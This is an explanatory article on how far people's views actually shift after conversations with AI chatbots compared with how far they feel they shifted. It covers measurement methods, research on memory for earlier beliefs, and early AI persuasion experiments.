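# Felt and actual belief change after conversations with AI

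## Actual change, felt change and how each is measured

People who discuss a policy, a health decision or a rumour with an AI chatbot often come away with a somewhat different view. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, for example, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured such shifts in three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models (the systems behind chatbots) and 707 political issues. People may believe that a conversation left their view unchanged when it moved them a good deal, or report a change of mind that never took place. Research on these errors draws on recent studies of AI persuasion and on an older literature about memory, introspection and survey answers, most of which concerns written texts, news events and human speakers.

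A hypothetical participant in such an experiment reads a proposal to charge cars for entering the city centre and rates her support on sliders from 0 to 100, averaging 50. A chatbot instructed to argue for the charge then talks with her for ten minutes. When she uses the same sliders again, her average is 61. The researchers ask whether the conversation changed her mind, and she says it didn't really, since she had always seen the point of the charge. Her ratings are close to the averages in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in which participants rated a policy on three sliders before and after a chat and the mean rose from 50.1 to 60.7.

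*Actual change* is the shift in a person's or group's stated view that the conversation caused. Researchers estimate it using ratings taken before and after the conversation and a control group. *Felt change* is how far a person believes their view moved, whether they report it directly or a researcher infers it from what they recall or imagine. The *awareness gap* is felt change minus actual change, and it is negative when people underestimate how far they moved. If a chatbot raised participants' support for the charge by an average of 10 points, but they believe on average that it raised their support by 4, the awareness gap is −6 points.

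The gap between actual and felt change affects whether people can protect themselves by *self-monitoring*, or watching their own thoughts and feelings for signs of influence. To do this, a person has to remember their earlier view, notice that their present one differs, trace the difference to its source, judge whether the influence was fair, and correct for it if it was not. Someone who misremembers their earlier view may not notice any change.

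### Estimating actual change

Researchers usually measure actual change with a pre–post design and a control group. Every participant first rates a policy. They then randomly assign some participants to a chatbot that argues for the policy and the rest to a control condition, and everyone rates the policy again. The estimate of actual change is the average change in ratings in the chatbot group minus the average change in the control group.

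The subtraction is necessary because ratings change even when nobody is arguing. People notice something they had missed when they reread the proposal, or they get used to the sliders. If ratings rise by 2 points among control participants and 12 among chatbot participants, the conversation accounts for 10 points. The rise from 50.1 to 60.7 is a before–after difference, so measuring how much of it the chatbot's arguments produced requires a comparison group.

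Control participants may do nothing, or they may have a conversation too. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), control respondents had a placebo chat inside the survey. Such a placebo holds constant the time spent and the novelty of talking to a machine, so the groups differ mainly in the persuasive content.

Researchers also have to track the direction of change. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot study, counts movement towards the chatbot's position as positive and movement away from it as negative, and reports the absolute size of the change in an appendix. Random changes in either direction cancel out in an average of signed differences, but they add up in an average of absolute differences and look like persuasion.

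This gives an average for a group. To measure the actual change in one person, a researcher would need both her rating after the conversation and the rating she would have given at the same moment without it, and nobody can observe both. The difference between her ratings before and after the conversation is a substitute, but Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, notes that such a difference mixes true change with measurement error, regression to the mean, and shifts in how people use the scale.

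Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme first scores to be less extreme the second time. If a scale has a mean of 50 and the same spread on both occasions, and the two ratings correlate at 0.8, people who marked 90 at first will on average mark 82 later (50 plus 0.8 times 40) without any persuasion. A chatbot that argued against their position would seem to have lowered their ratings by 8 points. The scale itself shifts when people change what they take its numbers to mean. A participant who has just heard what keen support for the charge sounds like may decide that her old 50 was really a 40, even though her view of the charge is the same.

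### How noisy one person's difference is

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats each rating as a true score plus random error. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance across people that comes from true scores. Set the variance of the ratings to 1 on both occasions, and write *r* for the reliability of each rating and *c* for the correlation between them. The before–after difference then has a variance of 2(1 − *c*). Each rating contributes an error variance of 1 − *r*, so error makes up 2(1 − *r*) of the total, and the remainder, 2(*r* − *c*), is variation in true change. Dividing true variation by total variation gives

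reliability of the difference = (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

which is the formula in Mohiyeddini for the case where the two ratings are equally reliable.

If an attitude scale has a reliability of 0.9, which is good for such a scale, and the pre–post correlation is 0.8, the reliability of measured change is 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5. Half of the variation between people in measured change is then noise. Reliability also equals the squared correlation between observed and true scores, as the chapter *Classical Measurement Errors* derives, so measured change correlates with true change at the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. Even if every participant reported exactly how far they had moved, their reports would correlate with measured change at only about 0.71. Correcting for this noise would raise an observed correlation of 0.4 between reported and measured change to about 0.57, before any allowance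 for error in the reports themselves.

The difference between two reliable ratings can itself be unreliable. *The reliability paradox*, a paper about laboratory tasks in psychology, explains that subtraction removes most of the variation between people, because those with a high first rating mostly have a high second one, but leaves the errors in both ratings.

The three-slider scale in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had reliabilities of .90 and .92 and standard deviations of about 26 and 27 points. Those figures imply that the random error in one person's before–after difference has a standard deviation of about 11 points, as large as the average shift in the study. If the errors follow a bell curve, a participant whose view had not moved would show a difference of 10 points or more, up or down, over a third of the time. The change from 50 to 61 on the woman's sliders could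 therefore be random error, and she might have been right about herself.

Averages are much less affected by this, because random errors largely cancel. With the same scale, a pre–post correlation of 0.8 and 500 people in each group, the margin of error around the estimated actual change is about 2 points either way. Difference scores are also not always unreliable, as Mohiyeddini concedes. If people truly change by very different amounts, the pre–post correlation falls and reliability improves. At a correlation of 0.6, the same calculation gives a reliability of 0.75, and felt change could correlate with measured change at up to 0.87 if introspection were perfect. If a conversation instead moved everyone by exactly 10 points, differences between people in measured change would be pure noise and could not correlate with felt change, even though the average shift would be clear and every participant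 might know exactly how far they had moved. A low correlation between felt and measured change is therefore weak evidence of poor self-knowledge unless the researchers also report how reliable the measured change was.

### Three ways to measure felt change

Felt change looks simpler to measure, since researchers can just ask about it. They ask in three ways, and the participant from the opening example might answer as follows.

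| Method | What researchers ask | Her answer | Felt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change question | Did the conversation make you more supportive of the charge, less supportive, or neither? | Neither | None (direction only) |
| Recalled prior | How did you rate the charge before the conversation? | 58 | 61 − 58 = 3 points |
| Counterfactual question | How would you rate the charge if you had not had the conversation? | 56 | 61 − 56 = 5 points |

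The change question is the quickest, but in its usual form it gives only the direction of change, not the size. The recalled prior gives a size but depends on memory, and people tend to remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were. The counterfactual question depends on imagination. It also covers only the conversation's effect, whereas a comparison with a recalled prior includes the effects of everything that has happened since. The two measures should nearly match over ten minutes but may differ over a month of news.

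Medical researchers have compared change questions and recalled priors with scores taken before and after treatment. Meyer, Richter and Raspe (2013), in *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings*, studied patients in a three-week rehabilitation programme. The changes concerned sleep, physical functioning and bodily complaints, and no one was trying to persuade the patients of anything. Of the 395 patients who completed every questionnaire, a random half rated how much each item had changed and the other half rated how each item had been on admission. Change computed from the recalled priors correlated with measured change at .60 to .71, compared with .37 to .48 for the change questions.

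The reliability formula, applied to the study's reliabilities and pre–post correlations, gives ceilings of about .81 for sleep, .87 for physical functioning and .69 for bodily complaints. The change questions' correlations were .48, .38 and .38, so noise in the before–after scores cannot explain the whole shortfall. The recalled prior did better partly because both ways of computing change subtract from the same final rating, which raises their correlation, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. Patients may also have remembered some of the answers they gave on admission.

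In the same data, answers to the change question correlated with patients' present condition at .17 to .31 but with their earlier condition at only −.11 to −.15. If the patients had compared the two, both should have had equal weight, with opposite signs. Once the researchers took the present condition into account, however, the earlier one still explained a further 10 to 15 percent of the variation in answers, so the patients had not simply reported how they felt that day. People have more reason to report only their present view when the question is political.

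### When people answer a different question

In 2017 a polling firm asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent answered "more likely", which appalled commentators. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, doubted that the allegations had won Moore any support. They thought these voters meant that they supported him anyway. This is called response substitution, where people answer an easier or preferred question, such as "what do I think?", instead of "how did I change?". Polls often ask people how they changed, and Graham and Coppock found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018 alone.

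If people use the change question to voice an opinion, they should report less change when they can voice that opinion beforehand. Graham and Coppock tested this with nine pieces of political news or information, eight of them in a survey of 417 people and one in a survey of 1,074. Randomly chosen respondents rated their support for the politician or policy before answering the change question. The share who reported any change was 10 percentage points lower in this group. According to the published *Errata*, the drop was 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents, with standard errors of 3.2, 4.3 and 6.2. Only the drop among Democrats is clearly distinguishable from chance on its own, but the pattern fits the explanation, since partisans have the most to express.

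The more telling test used experiments as a benchmark. Graham and Coppock took ten pieces of information that few respondents could have known, randomly showed each one to some people and withheld it from others, and compared the two groups' ratings to get the true average effect. Separate groups answered change questions. People in the experiment answered the counterfactual question after giving their rating. Those who had seen the information then imagined not knowing it, while those who had not seen it read it and rated again.

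One of the ten concerned Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked the change question, 87 percent of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57 percent of Republicans reported no effect. But in the experiment, the accusation lowered Republicans' support by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale. It shifted Democrats' support by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, because hardly any of them would have voted for Cornish anyway. Answers to the counterfactual questions implied a drop of 0.49 points among Democrats and 1.07 among Republicans, about half the actual effect on Republicans.

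Ten pieces of information and two parties gave 20 such comparisons. The change question pointed in the wrong direction in 12 of them and the counterfactual question in 3. The original article said that the effect was indistinguishable from zero in all three of the latter cases; the *Errata* correct this to two, the exception being the Democrats' verdict on Cornish. Random guessing would get about 10 of 20 directions wrong, so the fair conclusion is that the change question carried no usable information about direction, not that it reliably reverses the truth. Some of the comparisons are also shaky, because only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered a given change question in the smallest survey, and several of the true effects were close to zero. The counterfactual question did better, but its estimates still differed significantly from the experimental benchmark in 6 of the 20 cases.

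Applying this to chatbots has a further limit, because the counterfactual estimates pool two groups: people who had the information and estimated what they would have thought without it, and people who had just received the information and rated again. After a persuasive conversation, only the first kind of estimate is possible, and the experiments did not separately show that it is the more accurate of the two.

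The two formats still disagree when the counterfactual questions use a scale from 0 to 100, which can record smaller changes than a seven-point scale. In June 2023, Barari, Coppock and colleagues surveyed 5,011 Americans about Donald Trump's indictment over classified documents and gave a random half each format (*Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, 2025). Among Republican primary voters, 43 percent answered the change question with "more likely" to vote for him and 16 percent with "less likely". Those who got the counterfactual questions put their chance of voting for him at 64.1 percent, and at 65.7 percent had they not known of the indictment, a fall of 1.6 points. Even when the researchers counted a one-point difference as a change, far fewer partisans reported change in their own side's favour than under the change question. The survey cannot show which format is right, because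 more than nine in ten Americans had already heard the news, which left no uninformed group to compare with.

Chatbot researchers use change questions too. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), participants learned about recycling or public transport from a chatbot, an essay or a game and then reported how their attitudes had changed. In the chatbot group, 79 percent said the behaviour had become more important to them, compared with 29 percent in the essay group and 14 percent in the game group. Nobody reported a decrease. Most participants already recycled or took public transport regularly, so some may have answered "more" to endorse an existing habit. That would not by itself explain the large gap between the chatbot and essay groups, but it makes 79 percent a poor estimate of how many people felt their view had changed.

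### A test against tracked opinion

Trump's criminal conviction let researchers check both kinds of question against people whose opinions they were already following. On 30 May 2024, a New York jury convicted him on 34 felony counts of falsifying business records. The verdict came during one wave of an eight-wave YouGov panel that surveyed the same group of about 6,000 people every four weeks. About 38 percent of respondents had answered before the verdict and 62 percent answered after it, so researchers could compare the two groups and use each person's earlier vote intention as a baseline.

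Among people who had backed Trump in the previous wave, those who answered after the verdict were 1.5 percentage points more likely to back him than those who answered before it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when asked the change question after the verdict, 60.5 percent of these supporters said the verdict made them much more likely to vote for him, and only 2.2 percent reported any decrease. The researchers calculated that these answers, if taken literally, imply a gain of about 6 points.

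The answers partly tracked whether supporters stayed with Trump. He kept 99.6 percent of those who answered "much more likely" and 89.3 percent of those who reported no effect, but lost over half of the tiny group who answered "much less likely". The "somewhat" answers did not follow this order: he kept 90 percent of those who chose "somewhat more likely" and 92 percent of those who chose "somewhat less likely". The answers separated firm supporters from wavering ones, which is a difference in level of support. Because the panel recorded whom people would vote for but not how keenly, it cannot rule out that some supporters became keener.

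Answers to the counterfactual question were wrong here as well. In the wave before the verdict, panel members said how they would vote if the jury found Trump guilty and how they would vote if it acquitted him. About 10 percent of his supporters said they would back him only after an acquittal, which implied that a conviction would lose him 8 to 10 points. These conditional supporters did not leave after the conviction. Their support had been weaker all along, at roughly 66 percent in the days before the verdict against 94 percent for the others, and the verdict did not widen the difference. If their forecasts had been right, support in the group would have dropped by about 66 points, but the estimated extra change was an increase of half a point. Apparently people can use a counterfactual question, too, to express how committed they are.

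Part of the disagreement could arise because the questions measure different things. Someone who expects a conviction has already taken it into account, so her vote intention will hardly change when it happens, though it might differ from what she would say after an acquittal. But the verdict had no effect even among supporters who had not expected it. A more important reservation is that the counterfactual answers were forecasts, whereas a person who has just talked with a chatbot knows her present view and has to imagine only the view she would have held without the conversation. The panel therefore gives direct reason for caution about change questions, which people answered after the event, and less direct reason for caution about the counterfactual questions a chatbot study would use.

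### Why "how convincing was it?" does not measure felt change

Many persuasion studies ask participants to rate how convincing or persuasive a message was. The rating is easy to collect, but it describes the message and should not be read as felt change. A participant who already favoured the congestion charge can find the chatbot's case excellent without changing her view at all. Another may think the chatbot clumsy and still learn a fact that shifts her view. The rating and actual change also have no common unit, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. *Sensed but Not Told* therefore kept perceived persuasiveness and signed movement as separate outcomes.

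Communication researchers have studied how well such ratings track real effects, mostly with health campaigns and other written or broadcast messages. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found that the ratings had a correlation of .41 with attitudes across 40 cases, after correction for measurement error, and concluded that they are useful for choosing between campaign messages. Yet in 151 comparisons of two messages, the higher-rated one was more effective only 58 percent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

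These results are compatible because one is a correlation across people and the other is a ranking of messages. For example, users might rate one chatbot 80 for persuasiveness and move 4 points on average, while users of another rate it 60 and move 8. Within each group, those who found their chatbot more convincing may well have moved further, so ratings and movement would be positively correlated, even though the chatbot with the higher average rating moved people less. The correlation of .41 is also limited as evidence about felt change because it links the rating to people's attitudes, and people who like a conclusion may be generous to the arguments for it.

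Self-reports can track actual change better when researchers average them over whole groups. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants reported how much they had learned from a conversation with an AI. Across 15 experimental conditions, the average answer correlated at 0.87 with the conversation's effect on attitudes. In a second study, the correlation was 0.85 for effects on attitudes but −0.16 for effects on behaviour. People's sense of having learned something evidently helps predict which conversations change minds, but this doesn't show that people know how much their own views changed. A correlation stays the same if everyone halves their estimate or subtracts 5 points from it, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't measure the gap between felt and actual change.

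### What a study of the awareness gap needs

Estimating the gap between felt and actual change requires random assignment and a control group, preferably one that has a placebo chat on an unrelated topic. The control group should also answer the felt-change questions, because some people will report that their views changed even after a placebo chat. Without those answers, a researcher cannot tell how much felt change the questions themselves produce.

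Felt and actual change have to be measured on the same scale. If participants rate a policy from 0 to 100, their recalled or counterfactual ratings should use that scale too, so that the gap can be expressed in points. Participants should give their current view first, so that they have less reason to repeat it in a later answer. Researchers should ideally assign participants at random to give either a recalled or a counterfactual rating, because someone who has just recalled an earlier rating of 58 is unlikely to imagine a very different one.

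A baseline rating makes the estimate of actual change more precise and is the only way to check what people recall about their earlier belief. But participants may remember the number they marked and repeat it, which would make their self-knowledge look better than it is in ordinary life, where people don't rate their beliefs before using a chatbot. To address this, researchers can have a random subset skip the baseline. For that subset, the difference in final ratings between the chatbot and control groups still gives the average actual change, though less precisely. An experiment on dialogues about conspiracy theories has already varied when participants rated their baseline belief.

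Researchers should also report the average gap between felt and measured change separately from how strongly the two correlate across people. The average gap can be zero even if half the sample overestimates its change and the other half underestimates it by the same amount. Readers can interpret the correlation only if researchers also publish the reliability of the ratings and the pre–post correlation. With those two figures, anyone can calculate the correlation that perfect introspection would produce. In the fields that Mohiyeddini reviews, the great majority of studies that rely on before–after differences report neither figure.

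## Remembering what one believed before

To find out whether a chatbot has changed her view, the woman who rated the congestion charge has to compare her current view with her earlier one. She can ask herself what she thinks of the charge now, but unless she recorded her earlier view, she has to rely on memory. People partly reconstruct a past attitude when they remember it, and their current attitude is the easiest thing to base it on.

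The evidence for this comes from essays, group discussions, printed texts and an election campaign. None of the studies in this section involved a chatbot.

### How people rebuild an earlier view

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed an influential account of how people recall their past attitudes. As Wolfe and Williams (2018) summarise it in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, a person starts with her current attitude. She then infers what she used to think by applying an implicit theory, an assumption she may never have put into words, about whether such attitudes change. The woman in the example finds that she favours the charge at about 61, assumes that nobody changes their mind about traffic policy in ten minutes, and concludes that she must have started at about 60.

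People do not always assume stability. Those who have just finished a self-improvement programme expect to have changed, and Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2023) note in *From Primary to Presidency* that they more readily remember their past as different. Ross accepted that people apply these theories only under certain conditions. He did not explore what they might be, according to *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians recalled their earlier political views.

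A simple equation makes the consequences easier to see. Suppose some memory of the earlier view survives and gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, while the rest of the recalled prior comes from Ross's inference. Write *e* for the amount by which the person assumes she has changed. Then

recalled prior = *w* × earlier view + (1 − *w*) × (present view − *e*)

and subtracting this from the present view gives

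felt change = *w* × measured change + (1 − *w*) × *e*

Someone who assumes her belief hasn't changed has an *e* of zero and notices only the fraction *w* of any change. The woman moved from 50 to 61 but recalled starting at 58, so she noticed 3 of the 11 points, and her *w* is about 0.27. If she had expected the chatbot to move her by 15 points, the same *w* would have produced a felt change of about 14 points, more than the actual 11. On Ross's account, people can overestimate or underestimate how far they moved, depending on what they expect.

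Wolfe and Williams offer a simpler mechanism that could operate alongside this one. After someone reads an article, its content dominates what comes to mind about the topic, even when she tries to recall what she thought before reading it. People may also shade their recollections to look consistent, to themselves or to others. This explanation is awkward because it requires people to have noticed the change of mind they are hiding, a difficulty that Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014) discuss in *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, a student research paper.

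### Essays and planted arguers

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two early experiments that made the phenomenon well known. In one, Bem and McConnell (1970) used a standard procedure in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Writers who believe they chose freely typically shift towards the essay's position, while those who were compelled or paid a large sum do not. After measuring attitudes following the essay, Bem and McConnell also asked participants what attitude they had reported a week earlier. Control participants recalled their old attitudes accurately, but those who had shifted said their old attitude was the same as their new one.

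Goethals and Reckman (1973) got a more dramatic result with live argument. They asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including the bussing of schoolchildren to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later, they phoned students and invited them to discuss bussing in groups of four. Three members of each group had all supported it or all opposed it. The fourth, also a high school student, was secretly working for the researchers and persistently argued against the other three with prepared arguments. Opponents of bussing became much more moderate, and most supporters ended up against it.

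The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions as accurately as they could, and warned that they would check the answers against the originals. The former opponents of bussing recalled having been much more favourable to it than they had been. The former supporters recalled, on average, having opposed it, and they remembered being more opposed than the former opponents remembered being. Control students recalled their opinions with high accuracy.

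The control students' accuracy does not show that they remembered their first answers. A control student who had completely forgotten her answer and reported her present view instead would also have looked accurate, because her view had not changed. Dean (2007), in the blog post *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, says that the control students took no part in the discussions, and infers from their accuracy that the errors had nothing to do with forgetting. This does not follow, because everyone may have reported their present view, which would have produced errors only among students whose opinions had changed. The experiment shows that the discussions produced the errors, but it cannot show how much anyone actually remembered of their first answer.

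Goethals and Reckman also recorded what the students said about the discussion afterwards. Most said it had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported their original position, and "No subject reported that the discussion had had any effect" in changing that position. The teenagers may not have wanted to admit to the researchers that a fellow student had persuaded them. But the warning that their answers would be checked gave them a reason to recall their earlier opinions honestly, and their recollections were consistent with what they said about the discussion.

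### How much of a change readers register

Wolfe and Williams measured the size of the recall error in two experiments with introductory psychology students at an American university. In an online survey at the start of the semester, students rated the claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child on a scale from 1 ("completely disbelieve") through 5 (unsure) to 9 ("completely believe"). The researchers invited only those who had marked 1 to 3 or 7 to 9, and 128 took part in the first experiment.

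Seven to eleven weeks after the survey, each student read a text of about 1,900 words that presented one side of the research on spanking, randomly chosen to agree with or oppose the student's belief. After a short break and tests of memory for the text, students rated their belief again on an otherwise blank sheet. The experimenter then replaced that sheet with one that asked them to circle the number they had chosen at the beginning of the semester. The second experiment, with 117 students and a gap of six to ten weeks, used a printed text that students could underline and annotate as if studying for an exam.

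To combine believers and disbelievers, Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' ratings, so everyone starts near the low end and a rise means movement away from the original conviction. The last two columns below are calculated from the group averages.

| Group | First rating | After reading | Recalled first rating | Measured change | Felt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
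| Experiment 1, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 2, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

In the first experiment, readers of the opposing text moved by 1.79 points on average. They remembered starting at 3.58, so the change they remembered was 0.44 points, about a quarter of the measured change. The fraction was almost the same in the second experiment, 0.44 out of 1.74.

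A quarter is probably too low, because persuasion did not cause all of the 1.79-point change. Students who read a text that agreed with them also moved 0.42 points towards the middle. Subtracting their figures leaves an actual change of 1.37 points and a felt change of 0.44, or about a third. In the second experiment, the same subtraction leaves an actual change of 1.42 points and a felt change of 0.54, or 38 percent. The awareness gap is then −0.93 points in the first experiment and −0.88 in the second. If both groups assumed they had changed by the same amount, the subtraction also removes *e* from the equation above, so a third and 38 percent are estimates of *w*, the weight of real memory.

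These figures compare an opposing text with an agreeing one because every group read a text. For the second experiment, they use the separate group averages because the overall recalled average of 3.30 given in the article appears to be a copying error. The article reports the same average, standard deviation and test statistic for the overall rating after reading.

Readers who understood the text better did not recall their first belief rating more accurately, whether understanding was measured by recognising its sentences, answering questions about it or listing its evidence. Comprehension scores in the first experiment were generally low, so its null result is weak evidence, but the second experiment replaced the short questions with the evidence-listing task, and those scores did not predict accurate recall either.

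Wolfe and Williams also analysed why the opposing text led to larger recall errors. Once they allowed for how far each reader's belief had moved, which text the reader had seen made no further difference, as one would expect if people rebuild the old belief from the new one. But they calculated both belief change and recall error from the same first rating, which inflates the link between the two, much as the shared final rating did in the study of rehabilitation patients.

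### Forgetting a number and feeling unchanged

Because the researchers chose students with extreme views, some of the recall errors would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind. In both experiments, readers of the agreeing text remembered their first ratings as 0.42 points more moderate than they were. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since extreme first ratings tend to overstate people's settled views. A student who had forgotten her rating was also likely to guess too close to the middle, because an extreme rating leaves little room for error in the other direction. In the first experiment, readers of the opposing text misremembered by 1.35 points, and these effects could account for nearly a third of that. They cannot account for the remaining 0.93 points, because students were randomly assigned to the texts and the effects should be similar in both groups.

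The long delay is a more serious limitation when applying the result to conversations. The first rating was one answer in an online survey full of unrelated questions, and students had six to eleven weeks to forget it. Wolfe and Williams add that the original beliefs may have been weak. They expected few of the students to have children or to know the research, and some may have made up an answer on the spot, which would have left them little to remember. The same could happen when a researcher asks someone about an obscure policy just before a chat.

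Hessler and colleagues tested whether writing down a present belief distorts recall of the earlier one. Participants with strong views on whether television violence causes real violence rated their belief, then read a text opposing it 2 to 12 weeks later. Some then gave their present belief before recalling the old one, and others did the reverse. Recalling first did not reduce the error, which averaged 1.98 points in that group and 1.47 in the other, not a significant difference. This counts against the idea that people merely adjust their recollection to fit a rating they have just written down, though they could still have had their present view in mind.

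The same participants recalled their beliefs on three topics they had read nothing about, and their errors averaged 0.7 to 0.9 points. This baseline is imperfect because an experimenter had read them their original answers on those topics during the same session, supposedly to check the records. They still made errors of this size, which suggests that ordinary imprecision contributes a good deal to recall errors, even without persuasion or a long delay.

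Failing to recall a number is also different from feeling unchanged. A student might feel that a text had changed her mind and still not remember whether she had circled 2 or 4 in September. Wolfe and Williams did not ask their students whether they felt their belief had changed. They preferred the recalled rating because, they argue, a person can only judge a change correctly if she remembers where she started. That is a good reason to doubt people's answers about whether they changed, but it does not tell us what those answers would have been. The bussing experiment is the only one here in which students gave both a recalled opinion and an answer about change, and those who misremembered their opinions also denied any change.

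### Recollection during an election

Grady and colleagues followed American adults through the 2016 presidential campaign, which avoids selecting only people with extreme views. In May, 602 people rated Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders from 0 to 100. Just before the November election, 414 of them rated the candidates again and then tried to reproduce their ratings from May. In January, 329 did the same for their pre-election ratings. The study had no persuader or control group, so it measures how well people remember a view that changed for any reason.

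Present attitudes predicted recalled attitudes better than the original attitudes did. The standardised coefficients were 0.58 for the present rating and 0.37 for the original one in the first comparison, and 0.59 and 0.38 in the second. Noise in the original ratings is unlikely to explain this by itself, since the later ratings presumably contained similar noise. The difference may be partly because people gave the present and recalled ratings in one sitting, perhaps in the same mood and using the slider in the same way.

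Democrats who had preferred another candidate in the primaries rated Clinton 42.1 on average in May and 50.6 before the election, but they recalled their May rating as 46.9. They noticed 3.6 points of the 8.5-point change, or about 43 percent. They did somewhat better than the students did with spanking, perhaps because people had thought about Clinton far more and had talked about her with others.

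They were much better at remembering whom they had supported. About nine in ten Democrats correctly recalled whether they had preferred Clinton, and they were no more likely to wrongly recall backing her than to wrongly recall backing someone else. Among Republicans, 25 percent of those who had preferred another candidate recalled preferring Trump, while 13 percent of his early supporters recalled preferring someone else, but that difference could be due to chance. A choice between named people seems to be easier to remember than a degree of liking. So people might notice that a conversation had turned them from opponents into supporters, but miss a shift from lukewarm to keen. In the bussing experiment, however, even supporters who became opponents failed to notice the change.

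People also could not rely on their confidence. In the first comparison, the more certain participants were of their memory, the closer it was to their present attitude. In January, the researchers explained how current feelings can distort memories of past ones and asked participants whether this might have happened to them. Only 24 percent of the 326 who answered said it might have. That figure may be a little low, because the coders also counted answers that did not mention memory as denials. People who accepted the possibility had shown slightly less bias in their recollections of May, but no less in their recollections of November.

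### Attitude change without a memory of its cause

Even someone who remembered her earlier view perfectly would need to know what had changed it. An experiment with amnesic patients suggests that an attitude can change and stay changed even when the person has lost all memory of the event that changed it. In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) studied 12 patients who could barely form new conscious memories and 12 people of similar age with normal memory. They used a well-known effect in which people who choose between two similarly attractive things afterwards like the chosen one more and the rejected one less.

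Patients and controls ranked 15 art prints from most to least liked. They then chose which of two pairs they would rather hang at home, their 4th- and 10th-ranked prints or their 6th- and 12th-ranked ones. After another task, they ranked all 15 again. The gap between chosen and rejected prints widened by 2.33 ranks among the patients and 1.98 among the controls. Participants also had to say which prints they had chosen and which they had rejected. Of the prints they correctly identified as part of the choice, the controls were right about 91 percent and the patients about 44 percent, no better than guessing. In a second experiment, students who had to count tones while choosing and re-ranking changed their rankings as much as students who did not, though they remembered far fewer of the prints.

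Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge that the patients' attitudes could have changed while they were choosing, when they still had the prints in mind. If so, conscious thought may have helped change their attitudes, even though they later forgot those thoughts. This makes little difference for self-monitoring, because the patients had the new attitude either way and could not have traced it to the choice.

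A statistical objection is more serious. First rankings are imprecise, and a choice reveals something about preferences that the ranking missed. Suppose a patient prefers the pair he ranked 6th and 12th, but sorted the cards a little carelessly. He will probably choose that pair, and when he sorts the cards again, those prints will tend to rise even though his taste has not changed. The objection also predicts that patients and controls should show similar shifts. Lieberman and colleagues included a second set of prints that involved no choice, and its rankings hardly moved, but without a choice that set could not reveal any hidden preferences. A better check would have some people rank the prints twice before choosing. If the gap between the chosen and rejected pairs widened as much for them, the choice could not have caused it. With only 12 patients and no such check, the experiment is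 suggestive at best. It also concerns the effect of people's own choices, since nobody tried to persuade them of anything.

A conversation with a chatbot takes minutes, which leaves much less time for forgetting than a semester or a campaign, but research on *choice blindness* gives some reason to doubt that people will remember their earlier beliefs accurately. Experimenters at Lund University in Sweden asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Many people did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Researchers have also secretly reversed some of people's answers to questionnaires and asked them to explain those answers. Some participants defended the opposite of what they had marked shortly before.

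These experiments show how easily people can produce reasons for a view they did not hold shortly before. If the woman in the example says that she had always seen the point of the charge, and can explain why, her explanation is poor evidence that she saw it before the chat. But the experiments do not show that people forget their opinions within minutes. Some participants may have noticed the switch and been too polite to mention it. Others may have had no real preference between the faces, or trusted the photograph in front of them over their own memory, which is sensible when nobody expects a trick. The experimenters also gave participants false evidence about their earlier answer, which a chatbot arguing for a congestion charge does not normally do.

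## Whether people notice that an AI moved them

In several experiments, researchers have measured how far an AI system moved people's views and asked those people about its influence. In the best-known experiments, most participants denied that the AI had influenced them. In some newer ones, people whose views moved further also reported more influence. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers asked different questions, and some of those questions are poor tests of how well people know whether their views changed.

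### Imagining the judgement one would have made

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, ran one of the earliest tests in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. Participants decided whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five others from a runaway trolley. In one version the sacrifice meant switching the trolley to another track, and in the other it meant pushing a large stranger off a bridge. Before deciding, participants read a transcript in which ChatGPT advised for or against sacrificing one life to save five, but they did not talk with the chatbot themselves. ChatGPT had argued both ways when the researchers reworded the question, so they collected three answers of each kind and showed each participant one at random.

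The advice shifted judgements in both versions, but 80 percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without it. Because there were only two possible judgements, each answer also showed what the person imagined deciding without advice. These imagined judgements still leaned towards the advice the person had read.

The 80 percent figure proves little by itself. Suppose half of all people would approve of the sacrifice without advice, 60 percent would approve after reading advice in favour, and 40 percent after reading advice against. The advice would then have changed the judgement of only one person in ten, and the other nine could truthfully say they would have decided the same way without it.

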